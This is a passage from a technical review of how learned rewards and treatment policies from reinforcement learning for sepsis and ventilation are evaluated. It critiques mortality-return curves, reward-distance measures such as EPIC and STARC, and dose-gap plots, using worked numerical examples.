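| Sepsis | POfD | Rose in places | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Diabetes | NFQ | No consistent fall | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Diabetes | POfD | No consistent fall | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Diabetes | IC-GAIL | No consistent fall | 68.7% | 73.6% |
| Diabetes | D3QN | No consistent fall | 73.3% | 73.6% |
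| Sepsis | Dreamer | Rose | 15.4% | 22.1–24.8% |

The last row comes from Xu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Perera and colleagues. NFQ and D3QN learn values from the recorded data, while POfD and IC-GAIL are based on imitating clinicians. Dreamer, like medDreamer, learns a simulator.

In diabetes, ACIL had a clearly falling curve but an estimated rate of 71.3 per cent, worse than three methods whose curves failed. In sepsis, Dreamer had an estimated mortality of 15.4 per cent, the second lowest of the methods Xu and colleagues tested, after medDreamer. But Dreamer's curve rose, so a lower mortality corresponds to a lower return. Either its policy had a lower return than the clinicians did, or the estimate came from a different curve. Xu and colleagues don't explain which.

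The paper describes the curves for EZ-Vent and two other methods as generally flat or noisy. A completely flat curve would give every policy the average mortality, but the paper estimates EZ-Vent's mortality on the ventilation task at 13.8 per cent, 4.5 percentage points below the clinicians' mortality.

A method that fails the check should not get a mortality estimate. Perera and colleagues treat the rising curves as a sign of poor policies, but they still list those policies' mortality estimates alongside the others.

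### A perfect curve from severity alone

A falling curve shows that the estimates rank patients by risk under the treatment they received. The estimates can do this without containing any information about which treatment is better.

Suppose that 3,000 patients fall into three equal groups, and that within each group clinicians give a drug to a random half. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, without discounting. A model ignores the drug and gives both choices the same value, based on the group's overall mortality:

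| Severity | Mortality without drug | Mortality with drug | Observed mortality | Value of either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4% | 6% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Severe | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.0 |

Mortality falls in a straight line from 50 per cent at a value of 0 to 5 per cent at 0.9. But the policy has no basis for choosing between actions, because their values are always tied.

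Now suppose that random error in fitting adds 0.01 to the estimated value of withholding the drug. The policy then treats nobody, and mortality rises from the clinicians' 25 per cent to 28 per cent. If the error instead adds 0.01 to the estimated value of giving the drug, the policy treats everybody and mortality falls to 22 per cent. With bins 0.1 wide, starting at 0, no patient changes bin in either case, so the two curves are identical. Both policies also have an average estimated value of 0.51, which corresponds to 24.5 per cent mortality on the curve, even though the first would cause 180 more deaths than the second.

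Value estimates vary with the treatment, but usually much less than between patients. In Raghu and colleagues' study, the best policy's return was only 0.86 higher than the clinicians', on a scale from −15 to 15. Their network calculates how well the patient is doing separately from the *advantage* of each treatment over the others, then adds the two. The recommendations depend only on the advantage, but a curve of observed outcomes against the sum mostly tests the estimate of how well the patient is doing.

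At every SOFA level, the EZ-Vent policy chose high breath volumes and low PEEP more often than physicians did. For ARDS, guidelines recommend low volumes, on strong evidence. The EZ-Vent study suggests that low volumes may not suit every ventilated patient. That is possible, but the falling curve is not evidence for it, because a model that only detected severe lung disease would produce the same curve.

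### Reading a new policy's mortality off the curve

Researchers estimate a new policy's average return by off-policy evaluation, then read off the mortality at that return on the clinicians' curve. Raghu and colleagues estimated returns of 10.16 and 10.73 for their two learned policies, against 9.87 for the clinicians, and read off mortality rates of 12.8 and 11.2 per cent. They claim in their conclusion that mortality fell by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. This range matches the better policy's reduction of 2.7 points, plus or minus the sum of the error margins of the policy's and clinicians' rates. The other policy's reduction was only 1.1 points.

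With a mortality-only reward, the curve does little more than convert return into mortality. By the formula above, one unit of undiscounted return corresponds to 3.3 points of mortality, so a gain of 0.86 would mean a reduction of 2.9 points, close to the 2.7 they read off. The mortality estimate is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the return. An overestimate of 0.86, less than 3 per cent of the scale, would account for the whole estimated benefit.

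Other rewards have no such formula, so estimating mortality from their returns assumes that patients with a given return under the new policy die as often as patients with that return did under the clinicians. This is unlikely to hold, because patients with high returns in the records were mostly less ill to begin with. A new policy may raise the predicted return of severely ill patients to the same level, but that doesn't mean they would survive as often.

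A new policy can also change how return relates to mortality. Suppose a reward gives +1 for each step with a mean arterial pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. Among patients treated by clinicians, 10 per cent of those with 15 such steps died, compared with 40 per cent of those with 5, mainly because a stable pressure was a sign of recovery. A new policy gives every patient enough vasopressor to reach 15 steps. The curve relating return to mortality under the clinicians predicts that 10 per cent will die, but actual mortality could even exceed the clinicians' because the drug stabilises blood pressure without making patients recover.

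The data contain no outcomes for returns beyond the observed range, so mortality there has to be extrapolated. If mortality falls by 5 percentage points per unit of return and reaches 5 per cent in the highest bin, at a return of 2, a straight line predicts zero mortality at a return of 3 and an impossible −5 per cent at 4. Holding the curve level predicts 5 per cent at both. The data don't show which extrapolation is better.

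Averaging returns before converting them to mortality causes an error even within the observed range. Suppose mortality is 50 per cent at a return of −1, 12 per cent at 0 and 5 per cent at 1. If half the patients have a return of −1 and half have a return of 1, their mortality is 27.5 per cent, but the curve gives 12 per cent at their average return of 0. The same error might explain why the EZ-Vent study's mortality estimate for clinicians is lower than the cohort's actual mortality. Researchers can avoid it by reading off a mortality for each patient and then averaging the results.

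The estimated mortality also depends on the units of the reward. Yu and Huang report returns for policies trained on seven different rewards but don't state which reward they used for the curve relating return to mortality. If all seven share one curve, halving the best reward would halve its policy's return from 0.23 to 0.115 and raise the estimated mortality from 11.3 to about 12.8 per cent without changing the policy. They also define the lactate and prothrombin terms as increases, which are usually bad signs, so the reward favours deterioration unless the fitted weights are negative. They don't report those weights.

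### A steady fall and a bias against treatment

Liu and colleagues compared the values of their learned policy, the clinicians' practice, random treatment, and a minimal-treatment policy that never gives vasopressors and gives at most 100 ml of fluid per four hours. The learned policy had the highest value and random treatment the lowest. The values of the clinicians' practice and minimal treatment did not differ significantly. Anyone who used the steadily falling curve to convert these values to deaths would conclude that withholding vasopressors from every patient in septic shock makes little difference to overall survival.

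Their explanation is confounding by severity within the model's states. Each state mixes healthier and sicker patients, so less treatment looks better for everyone in it. This error does not show in the curve and may even make it look better. If a model put all 2,000 patients from the earlier two-group example into one state, it would value the low dose at 0.72 and the high dose at 0.27. Observed mortality is 14 per cent for the low dose and 36.5 per cent for the high dose, so mortality falls as value rises, even though the low dose is the worse treatment for both groups.

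To fix this, Liu and colleagues changed how they define the states. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement equal weight, even those that hardly matter for treatment. So before clustering, they applied *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds weighted sums of one set of variables that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another. The first set contained the patient's measurements and the treatments of the past 12 hours. The second contained the clinician's next treatment, the patient's survival, and whether the patient currently had sepsis or septic shock. They kept the five most strongly correlated sums and used them to cluster patients into 200 states.

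Patients with and without septic shock then fell into the same state less often. When they did share a state, clinicians had given them more similar vasopressor doses. This suggests that the new states capture more of what clinicians base their decisions on.

The remedy reduced the mixing but probably did not remove the bias. Liu and colleagues compared the four policies using the improved states, and giving almost no treatment still looked about as good as clinical practice. This may be partly because their modelled clinician picks treatments at random, with the frequencies seen in each state. A real doctor who notices something the data don't include gives the stronger treatment to the patients who need it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with better information could achieve better outcomes than their estimated value implies.

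### Stronger versions of the check

In the original procedure, a patient with 18 steps counts 18 times, with the same label each time. Discounting also distorts the values by making them depend on the step. With a reward of ±15 and a discount factor of 0.99, a patient with a 10 per cent risk of death has a value of 12 at the last step but 10.1 at the first of 18 steps. Using one value per patient, taken at a fixed time such as the first step after diagnosis, removes the repetition and much of the distortion.

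Some published confidence intervals for estimated mortality are too narrow or don't contain the estimate. The EZ-Vent study gives a 95 per cent interval of 29.09 to 29.11 per cent for its estimated mortality in MIMIC-IV. If a hospital treated 5,105 patients with the policy and counted the deaths, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points, so an estimate from old records can't be accurate to 0.01 points. Perera and colleagues give a similarly narrow range, 11.87 ± 0.01 per cent, from a test set of about 3,100 patients. For medDreamer in sepsis, Xu and colleagues estimate mortality at 14.25 per cent but give an interval of 14.6 to 17.5 per cent. They also claim a reduction of 11.19 points, which would put the clinicians' mortality at 25.44 per cent, above the upper end of the interval for clinicians' mortality.

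A better method is to resample whole patients, refit the values, redraw the curve, and repeat this a few hundred times. Liu and colleagues resampled patients and refitted their values 100 times. Their model rated 69.9 per cent of clinicians' treatments worse than its own choice, with 99 per cent confidence. As they point out, resampling measures random variation and can't detect bias in the data, so the 99 per cent confidence doesn't account for the bias against treatment.

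*Calibration.* A falling curve only tests the order of the estimates. To test their size, one can compare the average predicted return $\bar Q_b$ in each bin with the average return $\bar G_b$ that its patients went on to collect:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar Q_b-\bar G_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of patients in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. The estimates must be for the clinicians' policy, as SARSA's are, because the collected returns come from the clinicians' treatment. Suppose the predictions in three equal bins are 2, 5 and 8, and the collected returns are 4, 5 and 6. The order is perfect, but the calibration error is 1.33 and the predicted differences are three times too large. If the same exaggeration applied to differences between treatments, a predicted gain of 0.9 would really be worth 0.3.

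The MIMIC-IV patients used to test EZ-Vent were sicker than those in eICU, and 31.1 per cent of them died, compared with 18.2 per cent in eICU. The ranking of patients by risk still held in MIMIC-IV, but the mortality at a given return may not, which is another reason not to use a curve from one hospital to predict deaths at another.

A researcher can draw a separate curve for each group of patients with similar severity before treatment. In the severity-only example, each group would have a single value and therefore no curve. Splitting patients by severity leaves fewer in each bin. Raghu and colleagues' test set contained about 490 deaths, so four severity groups with ten bins each would leave about 90 patients and 12 deaths per bin, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. Three or four bins per group would be more realistic.

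Mortality rises with SOFA, so the negative of the SOFA score, used as a value estimate, would also produce a falling mortality curve. The value estimates should at least separate survivors from patients who died better than SOFA measured at the same time. A fitted mortality model is a harder standard. The one Liu and colleagues built for their intermediate reward outperformed SOFA, with an AUC of 0.85. Even value estimates that beat this model might only be better predictors of risk.

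A negative control with swapped treatments tests whether the value estimates depend on treatment as well as severity. For each patient, the researcher replaces the recorded treatment with that of a random patient of similar severity, looks up the value again and redraws the curve. If the curve hardly changes, it reflected severity, and its slope doesn't support the policy's choice of treatment. If it becomes much flatter, the estimates do depend on treatment, but this may still be because doctors gave more treatment to patients who looked worse than their recorded severity suggested.

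## Measuring the distance from a reference reward

Value estimates combine the effects of a reward with errors in forecasting. A researcher with a reference reward can avoid forecasting by comparing the two reward functions directly. This comparison is difficult because two rewards can have very different numbers and still lead to the same best policy.

### Why subtraction and correlation mislead

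A mortality-only reward of ±100 and one of ±1 differ by 99 at the last step of every stay, but their best policies are identical. Subtracting one reward from the other can also hide a real difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal everywhere, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Correlation does not depend on scale, but shaping can still distort it. Suppose a patient is either stable or in shock at each step, all four transitions are equally common, and $\gamma=0.9$. Reward A gives 1 for each step that ends with the patient stable. Reward B is A plus shaping, with a potential of 2 in shock and 0 when stable. Reward C gives 1 for each recovery from shock. The last three columns show the same rewards after the correction described below.

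| Transition | A | B | C | A corrected | B corrected | C corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable to stable | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |
| Stable to shock | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Shock to stable | 1 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Shock to shock | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |

B has the same best policy as A. C is dangerous because it rewards recovery without penalising relapse, so a policy can earn more by letting a stable patient go back into shock and rescuing her again. Before correction, however, A has a correlation of −0.37 with B and 0.58 with C, so C looks like the better match.

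*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that shaping can still make the correlation between two rewards' total returns misleading when trajectories start in different states. If two unrelated rewards are both shaped with a potential of −10 times the SOFA score, their returns mostly reflect how ill each patient was on arrival, so the rewards look almost the same.

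### EPIC step by step

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). It starts by putting each reward into a canonical form that removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and a treatment drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of the current state by 1, the reward and the average reward from that state both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. In the example, reward B averages 1.4 from the stable state, −0.6 from shock and 0.4 overall. Its corrected value for a recovery is therefore $-1+0.9\times1.4+0.6-0.9\times0.4=0.5$, the same as A's.

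The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. In the example, B is at distance 0 from A, and C is at distance 0.67.

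EPIC can give misleading distances for hospital stays because it assumes that the process never ends. If the state includes time, EPIC removes medR's whole potential and puts medR at distance 0 from a reward that only penalises doses. But the potential left over at the end of a real stay can change the best policy. A researcher can include that leftover potential in the comparison by adding a separate state for the end of the stay, with zero potential and zero reward from then on.

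### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for the reference $R_A$ and the learned reward $R_B$. *Regret* is the return, measured by the reference, that one loses by using $\pi_B$ instead of $\pi_A$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reference reward. $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies would do. If at some time step a policy would produce a transition with probability 10 per cent, and that transition makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, $K$ is at least 100. If the transition never occurs in the data, there is no guarantee.

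Even in the best case, the bound on regret is weak. With $K=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a reference of size 0.5, a distance of 0.05 limits the regret to 40. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1, two returns over 18 steps can differ by at most 33.1.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from data generated using a known reward and measured each one's distance from it, using transitions from random movement, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies by their return under the known reward, where values closer to zero are better.

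| Reward used in training | Distance: random | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
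| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The learned rewards at distances up to 0.10 led to good policies, and those at 0.40 or more led to bad ones. The experiment had only four learned rewards and none between those distances, so it can't show at what distance the policies become bad. The two methods based on inverse reinforcement learning also produce a policy while they fit the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. A good policy from such a method is therefore poor evidence that its reward is safe to train on again.

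A distance measured only on expert data can miss a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to match the known reward everywhere except near a false goal behind a wall, where Mirage is higher than at the true goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance on expert data is nearly zero. Hospital records resemble the expert data, so the comparison should also include plausible combinations of state and treatment that clinicians rarely chose.

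### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages pair every state with every possible next state. With age among the inputs, a 68-year-old could be 30 four hours later, and a learned reward's output for such a step is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the transitions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

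Here $S'$ is a likely successor of $s$, and $S''$ a likely successor of $s'$. They call the resulting distance DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). For learned rewards in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, it predicted policy performance significantly better than EPIC did. The last term can still pair states that don't follow one another, and Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. They also note that nobody had derived a regret bound for it.

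DARD would help less with CN-PR, whose reward depends on the current state and treatment but not on the next state. CN-PR's main extrapolation problem is unusual treatments, and DARD still includes these in its average over a wide range of actions, because a policy may try any of them during training.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also uses the transition dynamics. It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in how they divide the same expected reward among possible next states. For example, if a treatment leads to recovery half the time, giving 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise has the same expected value as giving 0.5 in both cases. One version replaces each reward with

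$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

then divides the result by its overall size and measures the difference. Any fixed policy $\pi$ will do, including the clinicians' practice, whose values researchers can estimate from records. The comparison then inherits any errors in those estimates.

Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, expressed as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance guarantees that choosing policies by one reward loses little return under the other, and a large distance guarantees that some choice between two policies would lose a lot. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Its upper bound also depends on the size of the reward rather than on how much treatment can change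 the return. In sepsis, the estimated gain over clinicians can be a small fraction of the reward's scale, so a loss that looks small on that scale could cancel the entire gain.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random decision problems, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. In a larger simulated task with continuous states, sampling errors inflated the STARC estimates. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a fixed passing threshold would have been useless.

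One advantage of EPIC is that it doesn't assume particular dynamics. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy if every move succeeds but different ones if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. EPIC could therefore reveal a reward that works at one hospital but would fail at another where patients respond differently.

### When the data contain few transitions

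Sorting the CN-PR cohort into 750 patient groups, as in the AI Clinician study, would give about 14 million combinations of group, treatment and next group. The cohort has at most 456,660 steps, so it could cover no more than about 3 per cent of them.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how EPIC's estimates go wrong when rewards are known only for recorded transitions. The usual estimate of each average divides the sum of the known rewards by the full number of sampled states and treatments, even if some rewards are missing. If a state has eight possible successors but the data contain only two, each with a reward of 4, the estimated average is 1 instead of 4. In a simulation with eight states, they applied random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times. The canonical value should have stayed the same, but its standard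 deviation was 2.84 with about 33 per cent of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over observed successors and adds four terms that cancel most of the remaining potential. In a grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the data covered less than 10 per cent of all conceivable transitions. EPIC was only slightly better than plain correlation at recognising equivalent rewards there, while SRRD was much better than both. SRRD lost this advantage when large random errors, which no potential can explain, dominated the rewards.

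Missing values are a problem for step-by-step scores from a clinician or a language model. They matter less for a network such as CN-PR, which gives a number for any input, but the researcher then has to decide whether to trust its outputs for inputs far from the training data.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used 409 patients from MIMIC-IV. They wrote or inferred rewards from the patients' records and used the distances to sort those rewards into five disease groups. Sorting with SRRD was correct 59 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of reward, and sorting with EPIC 57 to 61 per cent. Always choosing the largest group would be correct 46 per cent of the time. This tests whether a distance can be used to identify similar patients, not whether a treatment reward is correct. None of the papers that introduced these four distances compares a treatment reward with a clinical reference,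 so they don't show how small a distance should be in medicine.

### What could serve as a reference

The easiest reference to build is a severity score, for example a reward that subtracts the SOFA score at every step. If CN-PR were very close to this reference, the network's output would mostly reproduce SOFA, and a hospital might as well use the formula, which people can read. A reward for the *fall* in SOFA needs the separate end state. Without that state, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between this reward and a reward for *low* SOFA, although the two can favour different treatments over 18 steps.

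A guideline-based reward could subtract a point whenever a treatment contradicts a recommendation. A small distance would mean that the learned reward mostly follows the guideline, but a large one would be hard to interpret because guidelines don't cover most decisions. Suppose the learned reward follows the guideline perfectly, but the guideline accounts for only 20 per cent of the variance in the learned reward's canonical form, and the rest is unrelated to it. The correlation is then 0.45 and the distance is 0.53. Comparing the learned reward across pairs of treatments tests agreement with guidelines more directly.

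For cases without a true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large group is more likely to be right. In medicine, two rewards fitted to the same records can agree because they share the same confounding by severity. A large distance between them is more informative because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart on the same transitions, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever that is. Refitting CN-PR separately on the Boston and Amsterdam data and comparing the two rewards on the same transitions would be a good test.

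In a simulator, the researcher knows the reward exactly. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a simulator from MIMIC-III by combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects them. It has six physiological variables, three continuous treatment controls and separate models for individual patients. Unlike the earlier simulators ICU-Sepsis, EpiCare and DTR-Bench, it lets treatment change at irregular times. Its sepsis reward combines a smooth version of SOFA with a penalty on vasopressors.

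A researcher could simulate patients in MedGym, rank their trajectories by the known reward, fit a new reward to those rankings, and measure the distance between the known and fitted rewards. A small distance would show that the fitting method can recover a reward from such data, but not that a reward fitted to real records is right, because real doctors act on signs that the records omit. The researcher could imitate this omission by hiding a variable from the fitting method that the simulated doctor can see. Even a known reward can be an incomplete measure of a patient's recovery. Wang and colleagues monitor lactate separately as a safety measure, so a fitted reward could match theirs closely and still fail to penalise rising lactate.

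### Simplifying a reward so that people can read it

Without a trusted reference, a distance can't show whether a learned reward is correct. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest using shaping to make the reward easier to inspect instead. They search for the potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward, for example by minimising

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\,\big|$$

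which favours rewards that are close to zero at most steps. Another version minimises the change in reward from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow the trend over time.

Suppose a mortality-only reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death, is shaped with a potential of −0.2 times SOFA, so that the reward changes whenever SOFA does. Without discounting, removing that potential and adding another that equals 1 in every state before the end leaves a reward of −2 at death and 0 everywhere else, which a clinician can understand at a glance. In a cohort where 15.3 per cent of patients die, this reward's average absolute value per stay is 0.31, compared with 1 for the original ±1 reward.

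In 10-by-10 grids, Jenner and Gleave recovered simple rewards from versions with confusing or random shaping. But rewards learned from preferences in the grids still looked very noisy after simplification. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, plots of the learned rewards over time became clearer but kept some noise. The method removed shaping from the true reward without leaving noise, so the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

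For CN-PR, simplifying the reward could remove much of what depends only on the patient's state. Plotting the simplified reward against dose would then show a clinician mainly the part that affects recommendations. A saliency map of the simplified reward would also be less likely to highlight harmless shaping. The original and simplified rewards can still produce different policies in practice, because shaping can make training easier or harder.

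## Testing the policy that the reward produces

A reward that looks right on recorded care can still produce a bad policy, because the policy will depart from that care. Training selects the treatment with the highest estimated value in each state, and that estimate is often one of the least reliable.

Suppose 25 treatments are available for a group of similar patients. Ten are common, each with a true value of 0 and an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. The other 15 are rare and worse, each with a true value of −0.3 and a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate among the rare treatments averages about 0.57, compared with 0.08 among the common ones. A policy that picks the highest estimate will choose one of the worse treatments more than 95 per cent of the time. Checking the reward on recorded patients would hardly reveal this,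 since few of them received the rare treatments.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes policies learned from the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. The reward was one that few people would dispute, positive for survival and negative for death, yet the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the usual treatments had low estimated values. The data contained almost no untreated patients who were equally ill, so nothing contradicted a high estimate for minimal treatment.

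The list of available treatments can have a similar effect. When Gottesman and colleagues let the policy control only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. They found that it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the list.

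### How many recommendations have data behind them

The share of recommendations without data support is easy to estimate. For each test state $s$, the researcher finds, say, the 1,000 most similar recorded states, taking at most one per patient, and counts how many were followed by the treatment that the policy recommends. If $n(s)$ is that count and $m$ the smallest acceptable one, the unsupported share is

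$$U=\frac1N\sum_{s}\mathbf 1\big(n(s)<m\big)$$

The choice of $m$ depends on how precise the outcome estimate needs to be. With mortality around 20 per cent, five patients give a margin of error of 35 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes about 60 patients. The share of unsupported recommendations should also be reported by severity. If 5 per cent of steps come from patients with a SOFA score above 15 and every recommendation for them is unsupported, the overall share may still be only 5 per cent.

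A chart of how often the policy uses each treatment can't replace this count, because a policy could match the clinicians' chart exactly and still give each treatment to the wrong patients. Tan and colleagues publish such charts for clinicians and for the CN-PR policy, which favours minimal treatment for patients with SOFA scores below 8 and moderate fluids with some vasopressors for the others.

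The count also depends on which patients are treated as similar. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated both steps four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The later policies agreed with the original policy on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give about 4 per cent. A recommendation that changes when someone reruns the same program on the same data should not count as supported, even if many similar patients received that treatment.

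Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments with enough data to evaluate them. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues instead limit how much the policy can change the ventilator settings of patients with COVID-19. In each hourly step, it may change PEEP and the oxygen concentration by at most one level each. This prevents sudden jumps, but a setting close to the last one may still be one that doctors hardly ever use for such a patient. Several small changes can also add up to a large one within a few hours.

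### Dose-gap plots

Many sepsis papers test a policy by comparing its doses with the clinicians'. For each recorded step, the researcher subtracts one dose from the other, groups the steps by the difference, and plots mortality in each group. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero and rises in both directions, patients apparently did best when their clinicians gave the doses the policy would have chosen. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made this argument for the AI Clinician in 2018, reporting that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

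Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a policy on a reward that combined survival with changes in SOFA and lactate. They then plotted mortality against the difference between the clinicians' doses and the policy's, separately for three ranges of SOFA score. At scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the doses matched. Above 15, this pattern did not hold, and they advise against relying on the policy for those patients, for whom they had few data. Below 5, too few patients died for the plots to be informative.

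Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for two policies that nobody would use, one choosing treatments at random and one never treating anybody. Both produced the same U shape as the learned policy, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The policy that never treats gets its result because its recommended dose is always zero. The gap is then the dose the clinician gave, and the plot shows that patients on higher doses die more often. In the earlier confounding example, patients on the low dose died less often only because they were less ill. A policy that always recommends the low dose would therefore get an excellent plot, even though following it would raise overall mortality.

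The other two policies look similar because of how doses are grouped. Gottesman and colleagues used one level for no treatment and four levels with equal numbers of doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose at every level except the highest is close to zero on the plot. A policy's gap is therefore almost the same as the clinician's dose unless the policy recommends the highest level.

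Splitting the plot by severity, as Raghu and colleagues did, removes some of the confounding. But patients with SOFA scores of 6 and 14 still fall in the same group, even though the patient with the higher score is much sicker and doctors give that patient more treatment.

### CN-PR's adjusted regression

Tan and colleagues use a regression in place of the plot. At each step, they measure how far the policy's treatment is from the clinician's, in levels of fluid and vasopressor, and average over the stay:

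$$\bar d_i=\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sqrt{(\Delta^{\text{fluid}}_{t,i})^2+(\Delta^{\text{vaso}}_{t,i})^2}$$

They then estimate how outcomes change with this distance, adjusting for age and the other initial characteristics listed earlier. Using levels instead of doses avoids the problem of crowded lower levels. The table shows the change associated with one extra standard deviation of distance. The odds ratios are calculated from the published coefficients.

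| Policy trained on | Odds of death, Boston | Odds of death, Amsterdam | Support-free days, Boston | Hours to shock resolution, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | × 1.62 | × 1.72 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | × 1.82 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Mortality only | × 1.65 | × 1.79 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| Nothing (random policy) | × 0.99 | × 1.27 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

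Tan and colleagues conclude that CN-PR does about as well as the outcome-based rewards on mortality and better on recovery. They describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent and take this as evidence that the other policies' associations are not due to variation in treatment alone.

The random-policy control is less reassuring. In Boston, greater distance from a random policy is associated with shock resolving 4.2 hours faster (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 4.8 hours). In Amsterdam, it is associated with 27 per cent higher odds of death, more than half the increase for the NEWS2 policy. Both confidence intervals exclude no effect.

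Arithmetic probably explains much of this. A patient who receives neither drug is on average 3.2 levels away from a random treatment, while one on the middle level of both drugs is 1.9 away. Distance from a random policy therefore partly measures whether a patient's doses were extreme. In Boston, patients far from the random policy may mostly have been those who needed no drugs. In Amsterdam, more of them may have been on the highest doses, which are also 3.2 levels away on average. An uninformative policy can thus be strongly associated with outcome in either direction, so zero is the wrong baseline for the other rows.

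Tan and colleagues did not include a harder control, a policy that never treats. The distance between a clinician's treatment and that policy would be the amount of treatment given. The CN-PR policy also recommends little treatment for many patients, so distance from it partly measures dose. This matters most for two outcomes that the table omits, the average amounts of fluid and vasopressor. One standard deviation of distance goes with 61 ml more fluid per step for the CN-PR policy and 18 ml more for the mortality-only policy. Patients whose treatment differs from a low-dose policy must have received higher doses, whatever happened to them afterwards, so this difference does not by itself support Tan and colleagues' suggestion that the CN-PR policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment.

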